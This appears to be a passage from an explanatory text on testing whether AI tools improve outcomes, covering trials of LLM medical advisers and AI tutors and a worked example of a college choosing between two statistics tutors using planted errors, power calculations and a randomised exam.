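The hospital could take all these precautions and still not know whether patients make better decisions with the tool than without it. To find out, it would need to run an outcome test. Researchers have run several such tests on AI tools, and the results sometimes differ sharply from what the quality of the AI's answers would suggest.

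### Members of the public with an AI adviser

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems. They asked each participant what care they would seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions they had in mind. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

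When given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time and chose the right care 56 percent of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 35 percent of the time and chose the right care less than 45 percent of the time. People without a model chose the right care about as often as those with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

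In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Users often failed to pick out the right condition even when it appeared in a model's response. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions on the users' final lists, only slightly more were correct, at 39 percent.

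Each participant used only one source of help, so none could tell from their own experience that a search engine might have helped them more. Tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem either. On some topics, models scored over 80 percent on medical exam questions while the people using them scored below 20 percent. When Bean and colleagues replaced the people with AI models, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time, and their scores did not predict which cases real people would find hard.

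The participants read about symptoms rather than experiencing them. The trial took place in 2024, and newer models would probably do better on medical exams, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether people using those models would also do better.

### Students with an AI tutor

A tutor can also raise people's marks while they use it and lower them afterwards. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two GPT-4 tutors with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. One was a plain chat program much like ChatGPT. The other had the correct solution to each problem, a list from teachers of the mistakes students commonly make, and instructions to give hints without giving away the answer. Other classes had only their notes and textbook. After practising, all the students took an exam without help.

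| Group | Practice problems | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chat | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor that gave hints | 65% | 32% |

The figures for the two AI groups allow for differences in students' earlier grades and other factors. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, the version published in 2025, reports the fall in the plain chat group's exam marks as 17 percent. Without these adjustments, the fall was 3.5 points instead of 5.4.

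Students who had used plain chat did not notice that they had done worse in the exam than the others, nor did they think they had learned less. Those who had used the hint-giving tutor thought they had done better, although they had not.

Bastani and colleagues think the main harm came from copying answers instead of practising. Students most often asked the plain chat program for the answer. The program was right only 51 percent of the time when the researchers tested it, so it might also have taught students wrong methods, but students did no worse in the exam on the kinds of problem for which its method was usually wrong.

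A trial at Harvard had a much better result. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024) had 194 physics students learn one topic at home from a tutor based on GPT-4 and another in an active class. Half had the tutor in the first week and half in the second. The median score rose from 2.75 before the lessons to 4.5 after the tutor and 3.5 after the class. The median student spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with about 60 minutes of learning in class. Students also felt more engaged and motivated with the tutor, so here their impressions agreed with their results.

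Kestin and colleagues described this as learning more than twice as much. In the abstract of the published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), they wrote only that students learned "significantly more". The comparison includes 142 sets of scores for the tutor and 174 for the class. If the missing students were mostly those who disliked working alone, the tutor may look better than it was.

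The Harvard tutor also had step-by-step solutions written by the instructors, and it led students through each problem in order. This can't fully explain its success, because the Turkish tutor that gave hints also had solutions and did not improve exam marks. The Turkish trial compared the tutor with textbook practice when students were revising topics their teachers had already covered, whereas the Harvard trial compared its tutor with a class when students were learning new material.

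Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, assigned 334 university students to a textbook alone, an AI tutor they could use freely, or one they could use only after reading by themselves. They found that tutoring helped students learn. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes a trial of Google's LearnLM with 165 teenagers, in which a human tutor approved or edited every reply before the student saw it. The trial therefore did not test what a school would get if it bought such a system without the human tutors.

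A school can't tell from its students' enthusiasm which of these results to expect. In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, students' ratings of their own understanding rose by 1.1 points on a five-point scale with an AI tool and by 0.5 without it. The tool may have helped them as much as they thought, but the Turkish students who used the hint-giving tutor also thought well of it.

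### Sixty questions for two tutors

In this invented example, an agricultural college has to choose between two AI statistics tutors, A and B. Its students need statistics to understand crop trials, but the only lecturer who taught the subject has retired, and none of the other staff know it. The college hires a statistician who earns nothing from either tutor's maker.

She writes 60 questions with reference answers before she looks at either tutor. She words many of them as a student might, because people leave things out when they ask for help. One is "My p-value is 0.03, so there's a 97 percent chance the fertiliser works, right?" The reference answer is no, because a p-value of 0.03 means that if the fertiliser did nothing, a result at least this strong would still turn up 3 percent of the time.

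A second statistician answers the same questions without seeing the reference answers, and the two then settle any disagreements. Bean and colleagues similarly had three doctors agree on the right care for each case, and had four others list the relevant conditions without knowing what the first three had in mind.

Tutor A answers all 60 questions correctly, but it may still make errors on others. A tutor that is wrong 4.9 percent of the time would get all 60 right about 5 percent of the time (0.951⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the statistician can say with 95 percent confidence only that A's error rate is no higher than 4.9 percent. She would need 299 questions without an error to bring this limit below 1 percent.

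Tutor B makes three errors, or 5 percent. The 95 percent interval for its true error rate runs from about 1 to 14 percent and overlaps with the range for A. If two equally good tutors differ on three questions, with only one of them wrong on each, the same tutor will be wrong on all three a quarter of the time. The staff therefore have only weak evidence that A is more accurate.

The statistician also asks each tutor a few of the questions ten times, as Bastani and colleagues did with theirs, because a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. She does not count the repeats as extra questions, because she can't tell from ten good answers about averages how a tutor explains p-values.

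### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Some of the staff offer to read the tutors' answers before students see them. They can tell whether an answer is readable and uses examples from farming. To find out whether they can also spot mistakes, the statistician gives them 200 answers without telling them that 40 are wrong. The staff pass 28 of the 40 wrong answers (70 percent) and 152 of the 160 right ones (95 percent).

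These rates show what would happen if the staff reviewed 1,000 answers from a tutor that was wrong 10 percent of the time:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Passed by staff | 70 | 855 | 925 |
| Rejected by staff | 30 | 45 | 75 |

Of the 925 answers they pass, 70 are wrong, or 7.6 percent. Reading all 1,000 answers has reduced the error rate by less than a quarter, and they have rejected more right answers than wrong ones. Because the estimate is based on only 40 planted errors, the proportion of wrong answers they would pass in the long run could be anywhere from about 54 to 83 percent. Even at 54 percent, the review would not give much protection.

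The planted errors have to resemble the ones a tutor makes. If they were all slips in arithmetic, staff with a calculator could catch nearly every one, and the college would overestimate its reviewers. When Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 on their practice problems, it used a faulty method in 42 percent of its answers and miscalculated in 8 percent. The statistician therefore takes most of her planted errors from wrong answers that AI models have given, including confident explanations of the wrong method.

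The college decides that the staff will review the answers only for readability and relevance to the course, and it pays the statistician to check a monthly sample for mistakes.

### An exam without the tutors

Neither the 60 questions nor the review shows whether students learn anything. To find out, the college uses a computer to randomly assign its 600 first-year students, 200 each, to tutor A, tutor B or a textbook alone. The college needs the textbook group because even the better tutor might be worse than no tutor, as plain chat was in Turkey.

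Results like those in *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem* are hard to interpret without random assignment. Pharmacy students who used an AI tutor scored higher than those who didn't, but the difference could have been chance. Students with seven or more sessions scored higher than those with one or two.

The staff have to decide how large an improvement the trial should be able to detect, and they choose 0.3 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely marks are spread. If it is 15 marks in this exam, the improvement is 4.5 marks. With a difference of that size, a random student from the better group would outscore a random student from the other about 58 percent of the time.

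The statistician works out how many students each group needs:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 175

The 1.96 limits the risk of mistaking luck for a real difference to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of 0.3. To detect a difference half as large, the staff would need about 700 students in each group. Bastani and colleagues found that 12.3 percent of students were absent from an average session. If the same share misses this exam, 175 of the 200 students in each group will take it.

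The college assigns individual students and gives each a login that opens only one of the tutors. Assigning whole classes would be easier to organise, but students in the same class share a teacher and tend to get similar marks, so each extra classmate adds less information. With classes of 25 and a fairly modest correlation of 0.05 between classmates' marks, the college would need about 385 students per group. The drawback of assigning individuals is that classmates with different tutors may share answers, which would make the tutors look more alike than they are.

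Students use the tutors for ten weeks, lose access, and sit a written exam six weeks later. The Turkish trial tested students at the end of each practice session and the Harvard trial straight after each lesson, so neither measured what students still knew weeks later. The statistician writes new problems for the exam, and markers grade the papers without knowing which tutor each student had. Students who never opened their tutor still count in the group assigned to it.

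### A rule written before the results

Before anyone sees the marks, the staff write down how they will decide.

1. They reject a tutor that makes more than three errors on the 60 questions. A tutor that is wrong 2 percent of the time has only a 3 percent chance of failing this test, while one that is wrong 10 percent of the time has a 14 percent chance of passing it.
2. They buy a tutor only if its students beat the textbook group by more than chance can easily explain. With 175 students in each group, this takes a lead of just over 3 marks.
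3. If both tutors qualify, they buy the one whose students did better, unless the difference is under 3 marks and the other is cheaper.

The textbook group averages 58 marks, tutor A's students 59 and tutor B's 63. B's students lead the textbook group by 5 marks, with a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 8, so the college buys B, even though A made fewer errors. All three of B's errors were about p-values. The statistician writes a two-page handout on that topic, and the college reports the errors to the company.

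A's lead of 1 mark over the textbook has an interval of about −2 to 4, so A could be slightly harmful or nearly as useful as the staff had hoped. To show that A is no better than a textbook, the whole interval would have to lie within a range too small to matter. Researchers sometimes claim that two kinds of help are equal when they have only failed to establish a difference. For example, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a trial with 274 people in which hints from ChatGPT produced larger gains than hints written by people, but not by enough to rule out chance.

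The company will probably update the tutor within a year. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* combined many studies and found no significant difference in how much students learned with different versions of the AI model, though again this does not establish that the versions are equally good. The tutor's instructions can matter even if the model stays the same. Both Turkish tutors used GPT-4, yet their students' exam marks differed by 5 points. The college should test the tutor with new questions after every update, and consider another exam trial if the tutor starts giving answers where it used to give hints.

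### Whose knowledge of statistics the college used

| Step | Who did it | Knowledge of statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the statistician | Staff | None; they checked her qualifications and interests |
| Writing and checking the reference answers | Two statisticians | Everything the course covers |
| Planting errors | The statistician | Enough to recognise mistakes that look right |
| Judging readability and relevance | Staff and students | None |
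| Deciding what improvement is worth paying for | Staff | None, once someone had turned 0.3 standard deviations into 4.5 marks |
| Working out the group sizes and intervals | The statistician | How to design and analyse an experiment |
| Writing the exam and the marking guide | The statistician | Everything the course covers |
| Applying the rule | Staff | None; they compared a few numbers |

The statistician did two jobs that both happened to require knowledge of statistics. A college choosing between two Spanish tutors would still need a statistician to work out the group sizes and intervals, but it would need a Spanish teacher to write the questions, the planted errors and the exam.

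### A college with 40 learners

Small colleges do run trials. Malhotra (2026), in *A Faculty-Constructed AI Tutor for Personalized Learning and Remediation*, evaluated an AI tutor at his own pharmacy college by comparing 34 students' quiz scores before and after they used it. Scores can also rise because students have revised or seen similar questions. *Effectiveness and students’ perception of tutor-guided AI navigation in undergraduate medical education* reports a trial in Sri Lanka with a comparison group. Students who used AI with a tutor's guidance improved by 0.36 standard deviations more than the others. That would be a worthwhile gain, but the difference could have been due to chance.

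If the agricultural college had only 40 learners, it could still learn as much from the 60 questions and the planted errors, because neither depends on the number of learners. It could also watch 20 learners use each tutor. If a problem such as not knowing how to type a formula affects 1 user in 10, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of the 20 will have it.

The exam would reveal much less. With 20 students per tutor, the college would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 0.9 standard deviations, or 13 to 14 marks. If B were 4.5 marks better, the trial would detect this only about 15 percent of the time, but B's students would have the higher average about 83 percent of the time. So if the college has to buy one of the tutors and they cost the same, it should choose the one whose students did better, even though it can't rule out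 luck. The college would still have no evidence that either tutor was better than a textbook.

The college could detect a smaller difference with the same 40 students by copying the Harvard design. Each student would use A for one half of the course and B for the other, with a random half of the students starting with A, and the final exam would test both halves. Comparing each student's two marks removes much of the variation between strong and weak students. If the marks on the two halves correlate at 0.6, the college could detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, or 6 marks. But a student who gets used to copying answers from one tutor may go on doing so with the other, which would hide some of the difference between the tutors.

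To detect a difference of 4.5 marks with separate groups, the college could join eight others of the same size, for a total of 360 students. They could share one statistician, one set of questions and one exam, but each college would need to randomly assign its own students to both tutors. If each college used only one tutor, nobody could separate the effect of the tutor from that of the college.
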